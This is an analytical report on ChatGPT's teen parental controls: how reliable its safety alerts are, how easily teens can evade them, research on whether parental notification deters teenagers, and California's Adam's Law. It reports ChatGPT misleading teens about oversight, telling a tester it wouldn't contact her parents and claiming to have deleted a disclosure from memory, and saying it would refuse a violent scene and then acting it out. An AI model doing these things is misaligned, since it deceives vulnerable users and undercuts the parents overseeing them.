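OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute from its own records, which should show when each test account was linked, whether the software flagged a message and what a reviewer decided.

### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

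The institute also concludes that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how serious a single one is. In its tests, the new accounts triggered no alerts, and all four alerts came from accounts that had already sent many sensitive prompts. If the institute is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would be no better protected than someone with a new account.

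The results fit that explanation, but also several others. The accounts in the long runs had been linked for longer, so the activation delay could explain some of the difference. The new accounts were on the free plan, while those that produced alerts appear to have been on paid plans. OpenAI doesn't say that alerts depend on the plan, but the test can't rule it out.

The long runs also gave the system many more chances to react. They produced about one alert for every 200 prompts that needed crisis help. If each such prompt had a 1-in-200 chance of triggering an alert, regardless of earlier messages, 12 new accounts sending 30 of them each would produce no alerts about one time in six. This model is crude because messages in the same conversation aren't independent, but it shows that the result could occur even if earlier messages had no effect on alerts.

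The dates also cast doubt on whether the account's history explains the alerts. The self-harm alert in the later run came on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account didn't have weeks of history unless it had been in use before the round started. The disordered-eating alert is dated 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind, and the launch explains that timing at least as well as the account's history does.

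The other tests don't settle the question. The alerts that Ersoz and colleagues received within minutes came from an account they used repeatedly, which is consistent with the institute's theory. Nelson sent repeated messages without triggering an alert, which is some evidence against it.

The institute's more modest conclusion, that parents can't rely on an alert after a teenager's first disclosure, is better supported. Both the new accounts that had passed the activation period and the late and missing alerts of November 2025 support it. Whether the cause is a history requirement, a high threshold or a slow review matters to OpenAI's engineers, but in each case the parent gets no timely alert.

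### Quiet hours and study hours

ChatGPT's quiet hours mostly work. In the institute's tests, the linked teen saw a message that the parent had set quiet hours and couldn't open a chat. But the schedule follows the clock on the device the teen is using, so anyone who can change the device's settings can change when the limit applies. OpenAI may have designed it this way to keep the hours correct when a family travels. The institute wants OpenAI to enforce the parent's schedule instead of relying on the device's clock.

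Study hours are much weaker because they only make study mode the default. A teen can leave it from within the chat without the parent's approval. When testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it.

A student can get an answer without leaving study mode. The institute gave ChatGPT an eighth-grade geometry problem set and a high-school history assignment, 40 times on each of two accounts. The menu option "Show me the answer" appeared with 43% of responses on a linked 13-year-old's account with study hours on, and with 90% on an unlinked 17-year-old's account in study mode. Choosing that option usually produced the finished work, though ChatGPT occasionally declined.

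When study mode was off, a reminder suggesting study mode appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT then completed the assignment in all 80 of them. Before ChatGPT for Teens came out, it did so in about 80% of runs. The teen version was slightly more permissive about homework than the version it replaced.

OpenAI says the menu gives teenagers a say in how they learn, and that claim has some merit. Study mode worked well for testers who chose to stay in it. It patiently tutors a student who wants to understand the Pythagorean theorem, but a student with 15 minutes until the deadline can leave study mode and get the answers.

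Break reminders, which don't require a linked parent, were rare. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats, which suggests that ChatGPT bases the reminders on the length of a chat rather than the time a teen spends on the service.

### What held, and what a teen gets when no alert is sent

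ChatGPT succeeded most clearly at refusing sexual or romantic role-play. It refused every explicit request in the institute's tests, both before and after the teen version came out. It was less consistent when a tester treated it as a partner, for example by asking whether it was cheating on them. It also sometimes said it wouldn't act out a violent scene and then did so.

ChatGPT also generally refused to give out dangerous information. It didn't supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it wouldn't help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. Instead it told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of this advice sound.

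These answers matter more when alerts are unreliable, because the reply on the screen may be the only help a teenager gets. Here the results were mixed. The institute compared replies to the same 201 prompts that needed crisis help, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens:

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
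| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline also fell, from 88% to 77%. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%. The institute can't say whether the teen version caused these changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

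The rise in replies that mention a trusted adult is encouraging, since a teenager who tells a parent doesn't need OpenAI to do it. But ChatGPT may also mislead teens about what their parents will hear. On 17 September 2026, on a linked account with alerts turned on, it assured a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents. That may be narrowly true, because OpenAI, not the chatbot, sends the alerts, but a 16-year-old would probably take it to mean that nobody will tell her parents.

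## Do alerts to parents deter risky use, or move it elsewhere?

Nobody appears to have measured whether alerts to parents change how teenagers use chatbots. The nearest research, on alcohol, drugs and sexual health care, suggests that fear of a parent finding out changes what some teenagers do, but can keep them away from help as well as from danger. Chatbot alerts are unusually easy to avoid, so they are probably more useful for getting a parent involved than for discouraging risky conversations.

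The tests of ChatGPT's alerts can't show whether alerts deter risky use or move it elsewhere, because researchers posed as the teenagers. Ersoz and colleagues and the Youth AI Safety Institute recorded which messages produced an alert, but an adult posing as a 14-year-old has no parent to worry about when the email arrives. To measure deterrence, researchers would need real teenagers, some with alerts and some without, and a way to see what they do outside the linked account.

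### Three things an alert can do

If a 15-year-old with a linked account is thinking about hurting herself and knows that her mother might get an alert, she may decide not to write about it, or she may write about it in a different app that has no alerts. If she writes about it in the linked account anyway, an email alert may bring in her mother afterwards.

OpenAI can't easily tell whether a teenager kept quiet or went elsewhere, since either way the linked account contains no worrying message. If such messages became rarer on linked accounts after it introduced alerts, that alone wouldn't show that teenagers were safer.

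It is also unclear whether discouraging the conversation is good. Stopping a boy from asking for help with a violent plan is a clear gain. But a girl who avoids mentioning suicidal thoughts because of an alert still has the thoughts, and she misses a reply that would probably have urged her to tell an adult. Adam Raine's parents, however, allege that his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. If conversations can do that, preventing some of them would help even when the distress remains.

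### When would an alert deter a teenager?

An alert can deter a teenager only if the teenager knows that alerts exist, thinks one is fairly likely to be sent, would mind a parent receiving it, and has no easy way to have the same conversation elsewhere.

Some linked teens probably don't know about the alerts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from around the start of August 2026, explains that linking lets a parent "receive safety notifications in limited situations". A teen who accepts the invitation just to end an argument may never read that. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists five introductory pop-ups that new users of ChatGPT for Teens see. The one about wellbeing mentions extra care with sensitive topics and reminders to take a break, but none of the five appears to mention alerts to parents. No one seems to have surveyed linked teens on whether they know about the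 alerts.

A teen who does know about alerts may not think one is likely, especially if ChatGPT says it won't contact her parents, as it told a tester on a linked account. The institute published that exchange as a single screenshot, so it's unclear how often this happens. In another test, on a 13-year-old's linked account, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult.

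Replies like these weaken deterrence, but they may also keep a teenager talking on the one account where OpenAI can send an alert. They are a poor way to keep teenagers there, because a girl who reads that ChatGPT won't contact her parents, and then learns that OpenAI has emailed her mother, is unlikely to confide in ChatGPT again and may not confide in her mother either.

Teens' own experience with ChatGPT's alerts probably affects their behavior more than any promise about how the alerts work. In tests, alerts often came late or not at all. A teen who writes about self-harm several times and never hears about it from a parent will reasonably conclude that the alerts don't work, so any deterrent effect may fade with use.

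Teenagers differ in how much they would mind their parents being alerted. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 81% of teen chatbot users thought warnings to parents would be helpful, compared with 79% for referrals to helplines, 78% for content filters and 66% for time limits. Some of the 81% may have been thinking of other teenagers or younger siblings.

A teenager who turns to a chatbot for comfort has some reason to expect their parents to disapprove. Only 18% of parents in a Pew Research Center survey were comfortable with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and it was the only use in the survey that most parents rejected. CBS News reported that about one in ten teens had used a chatbot this way.

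Some teenagers may also want a parent to know but find it too hard to bring up. An alert would tell the parent for them. It wouldn't deter these teenagers, and there would be no reason to want it to.

Of the conditions for deterrence, the lack of an easy alternative is the hardest to meet, because a teen can have much the same conversation signed out, on a second account or in another company's app. Deterrence is still plausible because people in distress don't always plan ahead. A teen who has ChatGPT open at midnight may hesitate and go to sleep instead of looking for another way to have the conversation.

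Meeting one of these conditions also makes another harder to meet. A teenager who has read enough about parental controls to expect an alert has probably also noticed that alerts cover only one account. Alerts are therefore most likely to deter teens who are vaguely aware of them, overestimate how well they work, and act on impulse.

### Does the unlink notice discourage unlinking?

The unlink notice is a better deterrent than a safety notification in one respect. When a teen ends the link, OpenAI informs the parent, without software having to interpret a conversation or a reviewer having to judge how serious it is. A teenager who knows this can be fairly sure that a parent will ask about the unlinking.

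OpenAI notifies parents when a teen unlinks the accounts, but it describes no such notice when a teen signs out or opens a second account. A teenager who wants privacy without an argument therefore has a reason to leave the accounts linked and chat elsewhere. The parent then sees that the accounts are still linked and may assume that an alert would arrive if anything were wrong.

The notice is still useful to parents. If unlinking were silent too, a parent could lose every setting and alert without finding out. Some teenagers will also unlink openly because they object to the controls, and the notice then gives the family a reason to discuss them. But a parent who receives no notice knows only that the accounts are still linked, and little about where the teen is chatting.

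A parent who does receive a notice that their teen has unlinked can't tell why. The teen may have wanted to escape quiet hours or ask about something embarrassing, or may be 17 and tired of supervision. OpenAI also doesn't tell the parent what the teen does next.

OpenAI hasn't published how many teens stop using the linked account without unlinking it. That number would be the best clue to whether the notice pushes teens to leave in ways that don't alert their parents.

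### Evidence from sexual health care

The most direct evidence on how teenagers react to parental notification comes from clinics. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (Reddy et al., 2002) reports a spring 1999 survey of girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. The 950 girls who responded (85%) were asked what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives.

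Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. Among 17-year-olds, 56% said so. According to a summary by the Feminist Majority Foundation, an advocacy group, 99% said they would go on having sex. If the girls predicted their own behaviour correctly, notification would have discouraged them from getting care but barely reduced the risk.

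Eleven percent of the girls said they would stop or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, even though the survey made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives. This smaller result may matter even more for chatbots. A teenager with a vague idea that ChatGPT reports things to parents might likewise stop asking about contraception or drinking, neither of which OpenAI lists as a reason for an alert. That caution would have some basis, since Ersoz and colleagues did receive some alerts about health questions.

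A larger survey from 2005 found milder effects. It covered 1,526 girls under 18 at publicly funded family planning clinics in 33 states, according to the medical news site MDedge. If the clinic had to notify their parents, most said they would keep using it or would use over-the-counter contraceptives such as condoms. Only about 1% said their sole reaction would be to stop having sex.

About 60% of the girls in that survey said their parents already knew they were using a clinic. Notification would therefore have mostly affected the other 40%, who presumably included the girls with the strongest reasons for secrecy. Chatbot alerts probably also matter least in families where the teen would have talked to a parent anyway.

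Both surveys questioned girls who had already come to a clinic. *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services*, an analysis of American survey data from 2013 to 2015, covered sexually experienced young people more generally. It found that 22.6% of those aged 15 to 17 would not seek sexual or reproductive health care because their parents might find out. That is far below 59%, but the questions differed. Reddy and colleagues asked about a definite notification and included girls who would only delay or drop some services, while the later analysis counted people who wouldn't seek care at all because their parents might find out.

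These figures reflect what people said they would do, which often differs from what they actually do. They also apply only partly to ChatGPT. Under the rule Reddy and colleagues described, a clinic would have notified parents every time, whereas OpenAI rarely alerts them. A girl who avoids her linked ChatGPT account can also ask another chatbot within a minute, while no app can give her the HIV test she would miss by avoiding a clinic. Chatbot alerts will therefore probably lead fewer teenagers to go without help than the clinic surveys suggest, and more to seek it elsewhere.

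### Evidence from alcohol and drugs

Research on substance use better supports the idea that alerts could deter risky use. In *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?*, Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024) used a survey of 4,503 American teenagers aged 11 to 15 to test two explanations for why monitoring might reduce substance use. Parents who monitor more might catch and punish their children more often, or teenagers might hold back because they expect their parents to find out.

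The results didn't support the punishment explanation. Parents who monitored more were no more likely to know when their teen had used substances. But teenagers reported occasions when they had planned to use substances, or had the chance, and didn't because their parents got in the way or would have found out. If they had used substances on all those occasions, about 5% of the sample would have used in the previous 30 days, 1.4 times the 3.6% reported in *Parental monitoring deters teen substance use* (Dolan, 2024).

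Only 31% of the teenagers who had used substances said their parents knew. Deterrence apparently depended on what teenagers expected, rather than on how good their parents were at catching them. By the same logic, ChatGPT's unreliable alerts could still deter a teenager who believes they work.

There are good reasons not to expect alerts to have an effect of the same size. A parent who "got in the way" may have been physically present, and an email can't replace that. Pelham and colleagues also measured ordinary family life, asking whether parents knew where the teen was, whether they discussed the day's plans and how often they ate dinner together. A parent who links a ChatGPT account may do all of that or none of it. Drinking also takes more effort than switching chatbots. A 14-year-old has to get alcohol, find somewhere to drink it and come home without smelling of it, while talking to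 a different chatbot takes only a phone and a minute alone.

### Does monitoring tell parents more?

Alerts that deter nobody could still be useful if they told parents something they wouldn't otherwise know. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, questioned researchers' conclusion that parents should keep a closer watch on teenagers. Researchers had based this conclusion on many studies finding that closely monitored teenagers get into less trouble, but the usual questionnaires measured what parents knew about their children's lives, not how they had found out.

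Stattin and Kerr studied 703 children aged 14 in central Sweden and their parents. The parents' knowledge came mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and this source was also the most closely tied to lower delinquency. Teenagers with less to hide may simply talk more, although the results held whether or not the child was behaving badly.

Chatbot alerts may still tell parents things they couldn't learn by asking, and Swedish parents in 2000 had no such way to find out what a child was typing to a chatbot. But the study suggests that surveillance has a drawback. If a teenager responds to alerts by telling their parents less, the parents lose their main source of information and have only occasional email alerts in its place.

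Teenagers tend to tell their parents less as they get older. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies that tracked adolescents over time, found that disclosure fell by about 0.15 standard deviations and secrecy rose by about 0.19. Both changes are small. A chatbot isn't necessarily the reason a parent hears less from a 16-year-old than from the same child at 12.

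Advice from Scott Kollins, chief medical officer of Aura, which sells monitoring software, fits these findings surprisingly well. In Alaska Public Media's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots*, he recommends "frequent and candid but nonjudgmental conversations". He regularly asks his own two teenagers which platforms they use.

Aura's data also shows that monitoring doesn't stop all risky use, because its keyboard was recording all the sexual role-play that Maheux and colleagues counted. There was no comparison group without the keyboard, so the data can't show whether it deterred some children. Others may have forgotten it was there.

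Software that schools use to flag signs of self-harm would be another useful comparison, because a pupil can avoid it by switching from a school laptop to a phone. But the number of alerts it sends doesn't measure how many pupils decided to write somewhere else, and neither would any figure OpenAI might publish about its own alerts.

In the interview study *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), experts and parents disagreed about when chatbots should alert parents. Experts wanted to involve parents only in crises such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. One argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. Another said parents should be the last option because strict rules could backfire. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted an alert about even "the most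 minor conversation".

These predictions about teenagers come from adults, who were discussing AI companions rather than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's alerts are also closer to what the experts wanted, since they cover a few serious dangers and leave out the transcript. If OpenAI adopted the parents' longer list, teenagers would have many more reasons to talk elsewhere.

### How many risky conversations would reach a parent?

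A parent can act on a risky conversation only if it happens on the linked account, OpenAI detects it, and the parent sees the alert in time. The share of risky conversations that reach a parent in time is the product of these three chances, so it falls when more of those conversations happen off the linked account.

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose teenagers with linked accounts have 1,000 risky conversations, 600 of them on the linked account. If OpenAI detects half of those 600, it sends 300 alerts. If parents see 70% of the alerts in time, they learn about 210 of the 1,000 conversations, or 21%.

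| | Starting case | Better detection | Better detection, but more teens move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes place on the linked account | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| OpenAI detects it | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Parent sees the alert in time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Reaches a parent in time | 21% | 38% | 19% |

Raising detection from 50% to 90% almost doubles the share of risky conversations that parents are alerted to. But if the improvement also makes alerts more noticeable, and half of the risky conversations on linked accounts move elsewhere, parents are alerted to slightly fewer than before. In this example, better detection alerts parents to more conversations as long as more than a third of all risky conversations stay on linked accounts.

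The table leaves out families who never link accounts. If only 10% of teenage users had a linked parent, and risky conversations were equally common in the other families, alerts in the starting case would reach a parent in time for about 2% of all risky conversations.

It also counts conversations rather than teenagers, which makes alerts look less effective than they are. If a teenager had five risky conversations, each with an independent 21% chance of OpenAI noticing and alerting a parent in time, the chance of at least one timely alert would be 69%. But teenagers who move elsewhere probably have most of their conversations there. If 60% of teenagers had all five on the linked account and the other 40% had none on it, the chance would fall to 53%.

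Even 53% would be very useful if the first conversation weren't the dangerous one. The calculation also doesn't measure deterrence, because it includes only conversations that happen somewhere and leaves out any that the alerts prevent.

### Why send alerts that teens can avoid?

Alerts are useful mainly because they can reach a parent who didn't know anything was wrong. A parent with a linked account usually knows that their teen uses ChatGPT, but not what for. *What Parents Can See* found that teenagers' Reddit posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI companions more often than parents' posts did (27% vs. 5%).

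The researchers attribute this to what parents can notice. Parents can see hours of late-night use without reading the chats, and sexual messages stand out if they do read them. But a chat about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation. One teenager wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that they told things only to ChatGPT and not to their parents or friends. If a teenager like that is in crisis, an alert may be the only sign a parent gets.

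The study has far fewer posts from parents (139) than from teenagers (1,489), and people post about what worries them, so the percentages don't measure what parents know. But the explanation is persuasive, especially for ChatGPT, where linked parents can't read the chats.

OpenAI argued in September 2025 that it was better to alert a parent and risk a false alarm than to stay silent. That seems right when the parent is safe and reasonably calm, because a missed crisis can end in a death, which is far worse than an uncomfortable, unnecessary conversation about suicide. The argument also holds if alerts don't deter risky use. If half of all teenagers in crisis moved elsewhere, an alert could still reach the parents of the other half.

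Small obstacles may also help, because an impulse may pass while a teenager hesitates over an alert or sets up another account. The substance-use study makes this plausible, though nobody has shown it for chatbots.

### What alerts can cost

The clinic surveys suggest that the most widespread harm from alerts is that teenagers may stop asking for help. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT usually encouraged teens in crisis to tell a trusted adult. A teenager who avoids ChatGPT because of the alerts loses that advice and may turn to a companion app that doesn't offer it. The loss is smaller if the teen moves to a chatbot with similar safeguards.

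Alerts can also give parents a false sense of security. Ersoz and colleagues warn that families who rely on emails alone may underestimate dangers that produce no alerts. The harm is greatest if a parent stops asking questions because the accounts are linked. Parents learn most from what their children tell them, so replacing those conversations with alerts could leave a parent knowing less than before.

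The alert itself may endanger a smaller number of teenagers, like the one the institute's testers played, a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. Experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* raised a milder concern, that some parents would overreact or wouldn't know how to respond.

At launch, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. That plan would help when a parent is asleep or away, but it doesn't cover cases where the parent is easy to reach and is the source of the danger.

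For a girl in that position, unlinking her account would also be risky, because OpenAI would notify the father she is afraid of. Signed-out ChatGPT may be her safest way to ask the chatbot for help, because OpenAI then has no way to alert him. The chatbot can still offer a crisis line and suggest a trusted adult, who doesn't have to be a parent.

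## Which designs and laws would close which gap?

No single remedy closes every gap. Giving teen protections to everyone not known to be an adult would help most with logged-out use and false ages, but it wouldn't alert a parent. Compulsory linking would involve more parents, but only on accounts the company knows belong to minors. Crisis help that doesn't depend on a parent works in nearly every situation, but hotline staff can't check on a teenager at night the way a parent can.

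The table shows what a teenager would gain if one company, such as OpenAI, adopted each remedy alone.

| Remedy | Logged out | Unlinked or never linked | Second account, false age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen protections for everyone not known to be an adult | Teen protections | Nothing new | Teen protections |
| Identity checks | Teen protections, if visitors must pass a check | Nothing new | Teen protections |
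| Operating-system age signals | Nothing new | Nothing new | Teen protections, on the teen's own device |
| Compulsory linking | Nothing new | Parent's settings and alerts | Nothing new |
| Limits that outlast unlinking | Nothing new | Parent's limits, after unlinking | Nothing new |
| Schedules enforced on the company's servers | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Crisis help that needs no parent | Crisis help | Crisis help | Crisis help |

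None of these remedies would help a teenager who has moved to another company's app, unless that company adopted the remedy too. A law can require companies to do so, and California passed one in 2026 that includes several of these remedies.

### What Adam's Law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

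Any company that offers a "companion chatbot" in California must either determine its users' ages or give every user the protections for children. This duty begins in January, because the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets no later start date for it. But the protections don't start until July, so a company that chooses to protect everyone will have few protections to apply for the first six months.

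If a company allows minors, their accounts must start with these settings:

- The chatbot doesn't draw on past conversations in new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent using a linked account can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company may leave memory on for them if it has effective safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from returning to earlier conversations about risky topics.

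OpenAI would have to change ChatGPT considerably to comply. A linked teen's account has memory turned on in most regions and has no time limit unless a parent sets quiet hours.

The law also requires companies to promote their parental controls with reminders and tutorials, which might persuade some families to link accounts for the first time. Parents must be able to adjust each default and block access completely for a child under 16.

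Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis help, default settings or the chatbot's conduct. Only prosecutors can enforce the law's requirement that companies determine a child's age.

### Does ChatGPT count as a companion chatbot?

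The definition covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do and not on how a company markets it.

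Lawmakers understood it the same way. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, names ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots. The industry group TechNet objected to the bill partly because its definition included general-purpose systems.

The exclusions are fairly narrow. They cover customer service bots, certain video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, chatbots that colleges provide only for education, and chatbots that employers provide to their staff. The college exclusion doesn't extend to high schools.

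Signed-out ChatGPT is a harder case because it has no saved memory. A company could argue that it therefore can't sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If a court agreed, the law wouldn't cover logged-out use. But a court might instead treat signed-in and signed-out ChatGPT as one product, which does have saved memory when people sign in.

### Must a parent hear when a child disables a safety setting?

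The final text contains no such requirement, although some accounts of the law include one. For example, Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) lists notifying parents "when children disable safety settings" among the main duties.

The mistake probably comes from an earlier draft. The 25 June version required prompt notice to a parent if a child changed or disabled a parental control, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Mondaq also describes annual risk assessments, which were in the June version too. The final law instead requires an assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot.

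A teen can still unlink, and the law doesn't require the company to tell the parent. OpenAI's unlink notice therefore remains voluntary, and a competitor could let teens unlink without notifying the parent. Lawmakers may have thought the notice unnecessary once the child could no longer change the required defaults.

The law indirectly limits what a teen gains by unlinking. If no parent's account is linked, the default settings "shall not be changed". Suppose a mother turns on the chatbot's memory for her 15-year-old and raises his limit to four hours a day, and he then unlinks. On the most natural reading, memory turns off again and the limit returns to two hours, though the text doesn't say so explicitly.

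A teen with a stricter parent, however, has an incentive to unlink. If the mother had set the limit at 30 minutes, unlinking could give her son two hours. The law also doesn't require quiet hours, so a parent's 10 p.m. cut-off could still disappear when the link ends.

### Protecting everyone, or checking identity

Treating everyone as a minor until they show they are adults closes the false-age gap without relying on teenagers to give their real age. OpenAI reportedly does something similar for logged-out visitors, and the Youth AI Safety Institute wants the company to do the same for people with accounts.

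How much the protections affect adults depends on which ones apply. A filter on violent role-play would rarely affect someone drafting a report, but Adam's Law would also limit that person to two hours a day and turn off the chatbot's memory until the company actually knew they were an adult. A company with many adult users is therefore more likely to determine ages than to apply the protections to everyone.

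A company might prefer to combine the two approaches by checking the ages of account holders and treating signed-out visitors as children. It's unclear whether the law allows this, because the alternative to determining age is to protect "all users". A two-hour limit would also be difficult to enforce on someone without an account. The company could track time in the browser, but the count would restart on another browser or device.

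Second accounts create the same problem. The two-hour limit applies to the child's total use of the company's companion chatbots, so a second account shouldn't give the child another two hours. To enforce the limit across accounts, the company would have to recognise that both belong to the same child.

Identity checks would catch more false ages than a birthday typed at sign-up, but they don't link a teen's account to a parent, and a teen could still use an adult's verified account. People would also have to hand over a face scan or a document to use a chatbot, and some adults have no suitable ID.

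California may introduce such checks for chatbots in a browser. When a company can't get a user's age from a device, Adam's Law applies a standard from the state's social media law. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001* sets out that standard, which requires the company to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year.

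According to Eichen and Leong, the draft accepts facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else about them. A user's own statement of their age is not enough, so OpenAI will probably have to ask people who register on its website for more than a typed birthday. Eichen and Leong don't list predictions based on behaviour among the accepted methods, so OpenAI may not be able to rely on its current age prediction alone.

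The cryptographic option would protect privacy best, since a chatbot company would learn only whether the user is at least 18. Someone still has to establish the user's age first.

### How would age signals work?

An age signal lets a parent enter a child's age once on a phone or computer instead of relying on the child to enter it truthfully in every app. California created such a system in 2025 with AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, and amended the law in 2026 with AB 1856. The system starts on 1 January 2027.

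GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended rules. They work in this order:

1. When someone sets up an account on a new device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. An adult user answers for themselves, and a parent answers for a child.
2. When that person downloads and opens an app, its developer must request a signal from the operating system or app store.
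3. The developer receives an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

Suppose a father sets up a phone for his 14-year-old daughter, who opens the ChatGPT app and registers as 19. OpenAI would receive the 13-to-15 signal and have to treat it as the main evidence of her age. That age range would also apply when she logged in to ChatGPT's website from the same phone. It would apply to a second account opened there too, and OpenAI wouldn't need two weeks of conversations to notice that she was a minor.

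If a developer has "clear and convincing" evidence that the signal is wrong, it must use other information instead. The law's examples include age information from a parent about a child's account. The law doesn't specify whether a user's repeated statements to a chatbot that she is 13 count as such evidence. If they do, OpenAI could no longer leave accounts like the institute's test accounts in the adult version.

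The system has several gaps:

- Nobody checks the age entered at set-up, so a teen who sets up their own phone as an adult sends every app the same false signal.
- The signal describes the device's main user. A teen on an older brother's laptop may appear to be an adult, and the law doesn't hold companies liable for such shared use.
- For devices set up before 2027, the operating system must let the account holder enter an age by July 2027. The law doesn't require the account holder to do it.
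- Providers of operating systems under open licences, which let people copy and modify the software, are exempt.

Browser use is probably the largest gap. A developer requests the signal when someone downloads and opens its app, so a teen who only visits the website may never trigger a request. In Qustodio's Australian figures, twice as many children visited ChatGPT's website as used its app.

Lawmakers considered closing this gap with AB 1856, which in April 2026 included parallel duties for browsers and websites (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856*). The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that these duties would make every website request and collect users' ages. Lawmakers removed the duties in July, and the EFF dropped its opposition.

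An early version of the first law, AB 1043, would have given parents an option on the device to connect with an app's developer and manage the app's parental controls, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043*. The state Senate removed those provisions. That was a missed opportunity, because a common connection could have spared parents from finding and linking each of their child's chatbot accounts separately. It would still have depended on the child using a device the parent had set up.

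### Compulsory linking, and limits that outlast it

Compulsory linking would close the gap left by families who never link their accounts, which is probably much larger than the gap from unlinking. It would also make an age check more important, since a teen who registered as an adult would avoid both the teen version and the link.

Requiring teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's would mainly harm those without a safe or willing parent. A 16-year-old living with an abusive father would have to link to him, lose access or lie. A law could let another trusted adult take the parent's place, but a company would then have to decide who qualifies.

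Adam's Law uses an incentive instead. A teen may use the chatbot without a parent, but needs one to get more than two hours a day and, if under 16, to turn on memory. Teens who link their ChatGPT account to a parent's now mostly get restrictions. Under Adam's Law, linking could also bring benefits that they might want to keep.

The time limit won't give many teenagers a reason to link their accounts, because the average teen spends under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The heaviest users would notice the limit most, and they may be the most willing to claim to be adults or try another app.

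Limits could also outlast unlinking. For instance, OpenAI could keep the parent's quiet hours and feature switches in place for a week after a teen unlinks, but end the alerts at once. The teen could still stop a parent from receiving information, but unlinking during an argument about bedtime would not immediately lift the limits.

This would be safer than blocking unlinking entirely, because an abusive parent learns nothing from a time limit. It would still be unfair to a 17-year-old whose parent had set unreasonable limits, so the period should be short. In the meantime, a teen could still chat signed out or elsewhere.

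OpenAI could enforce quiet hours on its servers, using the parent's stored time zone instead of the clock on the teen's device. This is a smaller and cheaper fix. Families would have to update the time zone when they travel, a small inconvenience for a control that otherwise works well.

### Crisis help that needs no parent

Crisis help within the conversation is the only remedy that can reach a teen in every situation in the table. California already requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Because this requirement covers adults, it should also help a teenager who gave a false age. Adam's Law keeps the requirement and adds others for minors.

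If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless this risks serious harm to the child
- give the child a direct way to contact 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent service

If it notifies a parent, it must also tell the child. Separately, it must tell linked children in advance, in language suited to their age, that it may notify a parent.

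When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, a company could provide only the crisis line, even if the accounts are linked. Local news coverage in DanvilleSanRamon incorrectly describes alerting parents as mandatory in this case. The stricter June version required default alerts within 12 hours if a linked child was at substantial risk of any of several kinds of harm.

A company must still try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These duties may help a family learn what happened, but they apply only after the harm has occurred.

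A hotline can help a teenager whose parent is dangerous or who has no linked parent, and the help doesn't depend on a parent seeing an email in time. But a parent can take away pills or drive to a hospital, which a hotline can't do. When the accounts are linked and the parent appears safe, a company should refer the teenager to a hotline and also alert the parent.

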